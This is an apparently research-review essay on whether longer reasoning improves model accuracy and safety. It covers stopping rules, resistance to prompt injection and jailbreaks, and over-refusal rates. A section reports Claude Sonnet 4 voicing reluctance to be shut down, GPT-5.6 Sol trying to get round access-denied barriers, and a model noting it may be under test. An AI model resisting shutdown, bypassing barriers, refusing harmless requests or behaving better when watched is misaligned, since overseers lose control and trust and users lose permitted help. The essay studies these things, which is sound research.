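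Their own figure may be too low for other settings, because they counted only right answers that appeared in the first 2,048 tokens, and most of their traces had a limit of 4,096. But when they raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, the loss rate was still only 3.3%. Better stopping therefore seems to offer small models little extra accuracy on mathematics, although it can save many tokens.

### Rules that save computation

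The simplest rule is a fixed limit on thinking. Developers might set it too low if they base it on the length past which accuracy falls among unfinished traces. Zhou and colleagues show that this accuracy can fall even when no answer changes. Suppose three of four traces have the right answer, and two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75% to 50%. In the 1.5B model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but only because traces on easier problems had finished. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points over that range, so a limit of 2,048 tokens would have cut them off while they were still improving.

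**Stopping when the answer is stable.** Caldarella and colleagues tested this rule on models that reason about images. They made the model give an answer after each line of its reasoning and stopped it once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines.

| Stop after | Accuracy | Lines per trace | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Five unchanged lines | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
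| Two unchanged lines | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule shortened the traces by about half or more and lowered accuracy by two to three points. It could not distinguish a settled right answer from a settled wrong one. It may also have stopped models in the middle of a useful check, since a model partway through a recalculation will often repeat its old answer until it finishes.

The fall in accuracy is a firmer result than the harm rates, which are harder to interpret. By the researchers' definition, accuracy plus the harm rate should equal the share of questions on which some forced answer was right. That sum is 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% for the five-line rule. But a shortened trace cannot contain a right answer that the full trace lacks, so the two rows must come from different traces or different ways of counting.

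A stricter test of stability can avoid the loss, as Jiang and colleagues found with their four-prompt rule. But each test uses tokens, and the rule works poorly for some tasks. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* notes that a provisional answer to a programming problem takes about 600 tokens, and two correct programs may look different.

Caldarella and colleagues also compared VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged thinking, with DualMind-VLM, whose training taught it to decide whether a question needed thinking. DualMind-VLM produced less than half as much text, with almost the same accuracy (66.3% versus 66.6%) and a lower harm rate (8.6% versus 11.1%). The models may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that deciding which questions to think about may work better than cutting every trace short.

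**Stopping after a few candidate answers.** Kang and colleagues trained a small model to read a trace one sentence at a time and detect candidate answers. A second small model read only the question and predicted whether reflection was likely to correct an error. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate; otherwise it had to stop at its first. Across five sets of mathematics problems, this reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. Stopping at the first candidate on every question reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points.

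The combined rule lost 1.4 points on MATH-500 and saved 37.6% of tokens, while on the harder AIME2025 it lost 5.0 points and saved 21.7%. The researchers could also make the detectors more or less cautious. At one extreme they saved 12.0% of tokens and lost one point, and at the other they saved 40.7% and lost about eight.

Some of this loss probably came from the detector. On AIME2024, reflection after the first candidate raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 0.4 points, yet stopping at the first detected candidate lowered it by 4.2 points. The detector received only the question and a single sentence, so it may have misclassified intermediate results as answers. A better detector could reduce the loss, but this rule is unlikely to raise accuracy, because later reflection helped slightly more than it hurt.

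**Stopping on confidence or internal signals.** Some methods decide when to stop without forcing the model to give a full answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* describes several that use the model's token probabilities, treating low uncertainty as a sign that it is ready to answer. Others, such as DTSR and FlashThink, check whether the reasoning so far is sufficient. A further group trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Studies reported by Hu and colleagues give this last approach some support. In these studies, simple classifiers could detect from particular layers whether a model's answer was correct, and this information was closely related to when the model reflected.

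These signals take little compute to read, but a classifier trained on one model or task may not work on another. A more basic problem is that they estimate only whether the current answer is correct, while the decision to stop also depends on the model's chance of finding a better one. Earlier work on prompted second passes raised the same doubt about uncertainty, which identifies likely errors more clearly than fixable ones. The trained monitor in the replays by Zhou and colleagues targeted the right quantity, the harm from further reasoning, but it saved only 7–8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by about three points.

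*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* tested five models and found that some, when forced to stop, continued to reason in the space meant for the final answer. Some correct answers also came with weaker supporting reasoning than a full trace would have given, which matters to anyone who wants to check them. The tests also support the worry behind these methods, that further reasoning can make answers worse. When the researchers stopped traces at random points and sampled eight answers at each, accuracy at later points sometimes fell by more than their model of random variation predicted.

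### Rules that protect correct answers

**Voting among independent samples.** The model answers the same question several times from the start, and the most common answer wins. This takes several full traces, so it is a way to improve accuracy, not to save compute. On a two-option question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a vote among five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting corrects occasional slips but makes a systematic error more likely to win. With more than two options, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

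Majority voting would fail on some problems that Zhou and colleagues sampled repeatedly. They ran the 1.5B model eight times on each of 367 problems. On five problems, the model reached the right answer early but finished wrong in at least five of the eight runs, so most final answers were wrong. An overseer comparing only the final answers would see disagreement on some of these problems, but no sign that the minority was right.

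The samples need to be independent. The checkpoint vote in the replays used answers from a single trace, and it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in the smaller model and 12.5 in the larger. Early forced answers are often wrong, and they can outnumber a later correction. Hammoud and colleagues restarted from partway through a trace, which gives fresh reasoning from that point on but keeps any earlier mistakes.

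Another version selects shorter samples. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about nine points for every extra 512 tokens across all traces. Among traces that finished without hitting the token limit, it fell by only 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. Much of the apparent advantage of short traces therefore came from long ones that never finished, and some of the rest may reflect harder problems. Comparing samples for the same question removes differences in difficulty, but *Lost in the Noise* found that shorter answers are not always more accurate even then. This rule needs testing on each kind of task before it is used.

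The content of the extra text may be a better guide than its length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 traces from Nemotron-4B on AIME 2024. Among traces of similar length, those with wrong answers recalculated numbers more often and, to a lesser degree, contradicted themselves more often. Harder problems could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that recalculating causes errors. But the result suggests that a selection rule could look for signs of unproductive reflection without penalising every long trace.

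**Switching only after an outside check.** When tests can check a program or proof-checking software can verify a formal proof, a revision rule can keep the old answer unless the new one does better. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) tested such a rule in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, using programming tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. After each attempt, they ran the program and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0 for failing its tests and higher scores for passing programs that used less time and memory. They kept the best program so far and let the model try again, up to ten times.

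Because they kept the best version, a bad revision wasted money but could not lower the score. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily by between a quarter of a cent and one cent per round. Under the conditions they estimated from 50 tasks, the best policy was to stop as soon as the score reached a fixed threshold, no matter how many rounds remained. The threshold rises when quality is worth more relative to cost. On 50 new tasks, this rule gave more value after costs than another adaptive rule or any fixed number of rounds from one to six. This held for all three models at each of four settings for how much quality was worth.

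The experiment shows how well a stopping rule works when a reliable score is available. Because the results leave out worse versions, they don't show that the models' revisions were usually improvements. An outside check may help partly by rejecting bad revisions, even if the model learns as little from the feedback as the small models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* did.

An imperfect check can still protect right answers. The model in the earlier example starts at 90% accuracy and falls to 88.5% if it always accepts its revisions. A check might pass 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model switches only when the old answer fails this check and the new one passes, it keeps about 86% of its corrections, makes only 0.5% of the damaging changes, and finishes at 92.5%. These figures assume that the check's mistakes on the two answers are independent. The check protects right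 answers much less if the same flaw makes it reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

The check must also test what the user wants. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still fail in use. Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that its formal statement matches the original question. The check also has to come from outside the model's judgement, as GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken report on the DNA design task showed.

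### Ranking the grounds for replacing a first answer

An overseer who has an earlier answer and a different later one can rank the possible reasons for switching, from strongest to weakest.

1. **The old answer fails a reliable outside check and the new one passes.** This is the only ground here that compares both answers with something other than the model's opinion. Its strength depends on how well the check matches the question.
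2. **Somebody can confirm a specific error in the old reasoning.** This is a good reason to abandon the old answer, but the new one still needs support, because fixing one mistake may leave others.
3. **New evidence favours the new answer.** Good's theorem supports using it, provided the reasoner gives it the right weight, which models often fail to do with weak opposing advice.
4. **Most independent attempts agree on the new answer.** This is useful on questions the model usually gets right. It gives little protection against an error that the model makes repeatedly.
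5. **The model had low confidence in its first answer.** Low confidence is a reason to review an answer or collect more samples. It does not show which alternative is better.
6. **The new answer came later, followed more reasoning or stayed the same for several steps.** Wrong answers can have all of these features. At best they reflect how often revision helps on similar questions, so the overseer should switch on this ground only where corrections are known to outnumber losses.

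## Whether longer deliberation makes models safer

Counting corrections and losses works only once people agree on what makes one answer better than another. People who call a model safer may mean that it gives fewer harmful answers, resists manipulation, expresses better dispositions (such as willingness to be shut down) or behaves more predictably. Longer deliberation could help with one of these and not the others, so each needs its own evidence.

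### Teaching models to reason about safety rules

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a training method that uses deliberation to make models safer. Developers had mostly taught models to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding good responses or showing examples of them, so the models had to infer the underlying rules. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The model can then recall the relevant rule and work out whether it applies to a request. This should help most with requests unlike any in training and with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

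OpenAI still makes this argument. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, says that reasoning helps models follow the company's policies and resist attempts to bypass them.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to tell instructions from other text in its prompt, someone must have written adequate rules, and the model must know those rules and be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. The researchers claim only that extra reasoning helps with applying the rules.

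### Harmful answers at different levels of effort

More reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful request when the harm is not obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined information from different parts of the prompt. With the shortest prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. As with the mazes, the task took several steps and most of the gain came from the first increase in effort.

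A model can also give fewer harmful answers by refusing more requests of all kinds. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, therefore counted both complying with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one as mistakes. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on deliberately difficult requests. For each request, they sampled 32 responses with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority decisions.

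Thinking did not make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. It left the decision unchanged on 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. When the decision changed, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more of both.

Ri and colleagues also examined when the models decided whether to refuse. They cut traces at several points and sampled eight final responses from each. Even after the first fifth of a trace, the eight usually agreed on whether to refuse, and the researchers conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. If the model answers straight from the cut, this agreement does not quite establish their conclusion, because the responses could all comply early in the trace and all refuse by the end.

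In a more direct test, they had three other models label each sentence of a trace as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither, and found a switch between refusal and compliance in 15–34% of traces. They then sampled 100 final responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no detectable effect on the response, so most of the text that looks like second thoughts does not change these models' decisions. The other switches nearly always moved the response in the direction the text suggested, so deliberation does sometimes change the decision.

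Prompting the models to reconsider had mixed effects. One method that Ri and colleagues tested, SafeRemind, inserts into the trace up to three reminders to reconsider whether the request is potentially harmful. The table shows refusals with and without the reminders. The last column is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes between them.

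| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 19.2% | 6.0% → 11.0% | 7.1 → 8.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 67.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% | 8.2 → 22.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 66.7% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 14.2 → −3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% → 78.7% | 44.9% → 49.2% | 28.6 → 29.5 |

Ri and colleagues interpret such results as a shift toward refusing everything. That fits Qwen and GPT-OSS, whose refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose by about the same amount. Olmo also refused many more harmless requests, but it became better at telling them from harmful ones. Phi became worse at this and ended up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

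The effect of thinking also varies with model size. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier and the mid-sized models safer. The largest, with 235 billion, also became riskier because its unsafe responses gave people more usable help. The scores reflect how dangerous and practical a response is as well as whether the model refused, which may explain why the mid-sized models' results look better than those Ri and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B.

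A model can also reason itself out of a correct refusal, so an overseer cannot assume that a response is safe just because the model considered the risks at length.

### Resistance to manipulation

The evidence for longer thinking is stronger when someone is trying to manipulate the model. Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems alongside text the models were told to ignore. An attacker used that text to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In another test, the attacker planted instructions on a web page that the model had to read.

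In most of these tests, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and the success rate often approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks. In a few cases, a small increase in reasoning initially made an attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning effort, without telling them which level they faced. At each level, the testers worked until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

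| Effort level | Success rate of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Because the researchers set the effort level and hid it from the testers, this is good evidence that more thinking made the model harder to manipulate. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences among the middle levels mean little. Testers still succeeded in manipulating the model at the highest effort level.

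Within every effort setting except the lowest, however, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in cases of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult cases could also produce both long traces and successful attacks. Either way, an overseer might choose high effort for risky work and still examine unusually long traces more closely.

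Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more resistant to attacks when they reasoned for longer. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less secure. A longer trace is more likely to contain harmful or confidential material, even if the final answer doesn't.

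The benefit of extra thinking also seems to depend on a model's existing training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking helped most in models that were already resistant to attack, and that differences in model size did not explain this. Longer thinking may therefore do little to protect a weakly trained model.

Anthropic has published results with and without extended thinking for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working for someone else. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* covers coding, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* covers models that operate a computer. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, and those for coding come from tests without additional safeguards.

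| Test | Model | Standard | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, within 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Coding, within 200 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, one attempt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Computer use, one attempt | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.39% | 0.43% |

Extended thinking helped the two weaker models here and made almost no difference to the two strongest, which had little left to gain. Moving from one model to the next helped much more than thinking did. On a broader set of attacks, Opus 4.6 was sometimes easier to manipulate with extended thinking. Its perfect coding score also did not carry over to other settings. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within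 200 attempts.

### What models say about being shut down

Longer reasoning can also change the dispositions a model expresses. Besides the accuracy tasks, Gema and colleagues gave models 15 sets of questions about behaviour that could matter in more advanced AI. In a typical question from the self-preservation set, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and has to say whether it is okay with that.

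As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers analyzed this set of questions closely because it showed the clearest trends, so it isn't typical. Most other sets showed flat or noisy trends. On some questions, a model was less willing to accept changes to its training when it reasoned than when it answered at once, but reasoning for longer made little further difference.

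Sonnet 4's acceptance fell with reasoning, but it is unclear whether its short or its long answers better reflect its disposition. The short answers may be a habit from training. In them, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question by denying that it had any sense of self-preservation, and it may have considered the question properly only when it reasoned.

But the long answers may partly result from the writing itself. At the largest budget, Sonnet 4 described its reluctance in more emotional language, and each sentence it wrote became part of the context for its answer. Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters similarly changed their ratings after writing down reasons. Sonnet 4 also often questioned whether the preference it described was real or simulated.

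A model may not have a single disposition that its initial or later answer could reveal. Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown roughly half the time at both the lowest and highest levels of reasoning effort, which looks more like an unsettled response than a firm preference uncovered by longer thinking. It is more useful to report how often the model gives each answer at each level of effort, so that an overseer can look at the level at which the model will work.

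A model's statements about shutdown are also weak evidence of what it would do. OpenAI tested behaviour more directly by placing models in simulated workplaces where they ran into a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Because the effort setting was the same, differences in training probably explain most of the gap. The comparison does not show how either model would have behaved with less thinking.

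Higher effort can make such tests harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. A longer trace has more room for such a remark, so the model may not have been more likely to treat the situation as a test. But if it behaves better when it does, good results at high effort may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

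### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that keeps making the same mistake poses a different problem from one that makes unpredictable mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these by sampling many answers to the same question. They call the consistent part of the error bias and the part that varies between attempts variance:

error = bias² + variance.

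Suppose a model answers a question with two possible answers and is wrong with probability *p*. One standard way of dividing this error splits *p* into a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The error is mostly variance when the model is only occasionally wrong, and all bias when it is always wrong.

Two hypothetical models each have a 20% error rate on 100 such questions. Model A always gets the same 20 questions wrong and the other 80 right, while Model B has a 20% chance of error on every question.

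| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 20% | 20% |
| Squared bias | 20% | 4% |
| Variance | 0% | 16% |
| Variance as a share of error | 0% | 80% |

Asking again doesn't lower model A's error rate, while a majority vote among five independent attempts would lower model B's to about 6%. But model B is not necessarily safer. If the questions are harmful requests and an error means complying, someone who repeats each request ten times will get help at least once on about 89% of them from model B, and on only 20% from model A. Model A's failures are also easier to find in testing and fix.

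Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error due to variance in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using science questions, programming tasks and the same safety questions that Gema used. They first grouped questions by a model's average reasoning length and found that this share was larger on questions with longer reasoning. They take this as a sign that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

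This grouping provides little evidence about whether longer reasoning causes inconsistent errors because, as the researchers acknowledge, sorting questions by length also sorts them by difficulty. They therefore split the answers to each science question at that question's median reasoning length. The variance share was still substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar.

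Even among attempts at the same question, an early mistake could make an attempt both longer and less typical, so setting the reasoning budget directly gives the best evidence of cause. With larger budgets, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that a larger budget usually makes errors slightly more consistent, even though an unusually long trace is a sign of inconsistency.

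The variance share can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model always gets ten of 100 questions wrong and has a 20% chance of error on each of another 50. Its average error is 20%, and variance makes up 40% of that. If more thinking fixes the ten consistent mistakes and changes nothing else, the average error halves to 10% but the variance share doubles to 80%. An overseer therefore needs to know the amount of each kind of error as well as the ratio between them.

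The study also cannot show how often advanced models will pursue wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with well-defined targets, and they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing for those tasks. They warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model toward a poorly chosen objective. Such a model could become more predictable by pursuing that objective more reliably, which would not make it safer.

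### When there is no answer key

Bias has a clear meaning only when there is a right answer, so for open-ended versions of the safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much a model's answers differed from one another. They found more variation on questions where models reasoned for longer, but that doesn't show whether the answers became better or worse.

The same problem affects the count of right-to-wrong changes. If accepting shutdown is the right answer, Sonnet 4's fall from 60% to 47% means that longer reasoning turned at least 13 of every 60 right answers wrong, a damage rate of at least 22%. Someone more concerned with honesty might object to a flat denial of any inner preference, because nobody knows whether the denial is true, and might therefore count some of the same changes as corrections.

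People can also disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, more reasoning gave little protection against attempts to obtain information with both legitimate and harmful uses. The researchers mostly blame the scoring software, which treated some answers as violations when OpenAI's own policies may have allowed them. In one case, it marked a general description of how people plagiarise as help with wrongdoing. Their explanation is plausible, but an answer can comply with a company's policy and still help someone do harm. More reasoning may make a model better at applying the policy, but it doesn't settle whether the policy is good.

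Even when people agree on which answers are harmful, they may weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. If one in ten dangerous-sounding requests really is harmful, then at the rates Ri and colleagues measured, the reminders would make Olmo give 3.8 fewer harmful answers per 100 requests but refuse 21.3 more harmless ones. That is between five and six unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Many people would accept this if the harmful answers could help someone build a weapon, but not if they were just rude.

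An overseer can still use the break-even arithmetic on such questions, but needs to choose a standard first. Several people could judge a sample of initial answers against written criteria before they see any revisions, so that a long, persuasive justification does not change the criteria. They could then judge the revised answers in the same way, without knowing which came later. If they still disagree about a case, it is better to report it as disputed than to count it as a correction or a loss.

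## How overseers interpret long reasoning

Most people who rely on a reasoning model see its final answer, and perhaps some of its reasoning, but not its initial answer for comparison. How long they wait and how much text they see may affect how much they trust the final answer, even when neither is related to whether it is right.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in an answer. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, older models that do not reason before answering. In one experiment, 179 people each read explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and some were short (24 to 34 words).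 Others stated only the answer and the model's confidence level, in about nine words. The models had already chosen their answers, so the extra text could not have made the answers more accurate.

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, is 0.5 for guessing. It averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, a difference well within chance.

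Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded, regardless of how sure the models were. People reached about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the text. People judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence.

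A reasoning trace might be more useful than an explanation written afterwards, because it can contain doubts and failed attempts. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people playing hiring managers. Participants decided whether to hire each candidate, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. In the second half, they also knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and were told that the AI did not have this information.

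| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra human information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even when they had important information that the AI lacked. The length of the reasoning made no reliable difference. The extensive version gave three arguments for the recommendation and the brief version gave only the first, so one complete argument may have been enough to persuade most readers.

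The extra information raised people's accuracy by 18.2 points without visible reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that visible reasoning led people to neglect what they knew. This neglect probably explains part of the difference, but visible reasoning had also slightly improved decisions in the first half, leaving less room for improvement in the second.

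In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. High school graduates judged answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which most of them could not solve themselves. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
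|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their figures do not support this for full traces, because people who saw one accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Their conclusion better fits the results for the one-sided argument that another model wrote afterwards. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so only the largest differences are informative.

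Readers were poor at telling whether a trace had helped them judge an answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Wrong answers may have come with more confusing traces, which would have made confusion a useful warning.

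Seeing a model's reasoning therefore seems to make people more willing to accept its answer, and it sometimes helps them judge that answer. None of these experiments shows that a longer trace helps more than a shorter one.

### Waiting for an answer

People can take a delay as a sign of careful thought even when the delay is artificial. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice. The researchers held back the first word of each response for two, nine or 20 seconds, then showed the text at the same speed for everyone.

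People rated the responses' thoughtfulness 5.76 on a seven-point scale after two-second waits, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the responses slightly more useful after nine seconds than after two. Their trust in the information did not reliably change. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

Slowness can also count against a system. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people rated virtual characters as less competent when the characters took longer to reply. People probably expect quick replies in a conversation but tolerate longer waits when they ask for help with writing.

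The largest study, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), found no benefit from waiting. It analysed 324,029 conversations on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Busy servers sometimes slowed a model down for reasons unrelated to the question. Doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning a vote by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, a range that includes no effect. Longer waits also made visitors slightly less likely to ask a second question.

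How an answer appeared on the screen mattered far more. The website sometimes reused a stored answer and displayed it all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. An overseer comparing a quick answer with a deliberated one could make the same mistake if the two are displayed differently.

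### What a long trace suggests

Long traces are often a warning sign of error. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the test. The lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped considerably, so length alone could not show whether a particular trace was right.

Question difficulty explains some of this pattern. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) therefore compared attempts at the same questions by people and by six reasoning models. On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models wrote more when they failed. On a set of intuitive reasoning questions, models' traces were about 28% shorter when the answer was right.

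An overseer who expects models to behave like people could therefore misread a long trace. People who spend longer on a puzzle than others have often kept working until they solved it, while a model may keep writing because it is stuck. Among traces of similar length, the failed ones contained more hedging on the puzzles and more repetition on a third task, which tested relational reasoning.

The pattern for length did not clearly recur in the third task. When Wang analysed the models separately from the people, the models' right answers had longer traces than their wrong ones, but each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also answered each question only once, so the study compares different models on the same question and does not measure how one model's attempts at it vary.

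Longer reasoning can raise accuracy even if long traces are wrong more often. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. In 70, it finds a sound method and finishes after 2,000 tokens. In the other 30, it runs into contradictions and continues to 8,000 tokens.

| Attempts | Final length | Right if stopped at 2,000 tokens | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 that go smoothly | 2,000 tokens | 63 | 63 |
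| 30 that run into trouble | 8,000 tokens | 3 | 12 |
| All 100 | | 66 | 75 |

Letting the model continue past 2,000 tokens raises its accuracy from 66% to 75%. Yet the long traces are right only 40% of the time, compared with 90% for the short ones, because the model thinks longer when it is having trouble and the extra thinking only partly helps. The overseer should therefore trust an answer less when it follows a long trace, but cutting every trace at 2,000 tokens would lose nine right answers out of every 100.

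Researchers have also tested length as a measure of confidence, treating shorter traces as more likely to be right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites work by Devic and colleagues in which this measure had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. Readers in the Steyvers experiments did worse when judging from the explanations, although the questions and models were different. In Althoubi's own tests, length reached an AUC of 0.965 on one benchmark, but it worked best in a model with no reasoning training. Greater length may therefore be a sign of trouble with an answer in ordinary writing as well as in deliberation.

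Training and habit also affect length. Caldarella and colleagues found that, on questions about images, models could often answer correctly before writing any reasoning but still wrote a long trace. A trace's length is therefore useful when compared with the same model's usual length on similar questions.

### Stated confidence

An overseer can ask the model how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. But forcing them to reason for longer than they otherwise would did not reliably improve it further. The models also rarely gave a confidence below 55%, so their stated confidence in a doubtful answer could be too high.

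*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a less favourable result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to predict how confident experts were in scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, its overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget increased from zero to 384 tokens. On statements about causes of cancer, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

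The two results are compatible because a model can become better at judging its own answers while becoming worse at estimating how sure experts are. The increases in overconfidence also came within the first few hundred tokens, so they mainly show the effect of a little thinking compared with none.

A model's stated confidence can also rise because its reasoning sounds convincing. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number a model gives may reflect its training, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding text. If reasoning leads a model to a wrong answer, the same reasoning may also lead it to report high confidence.

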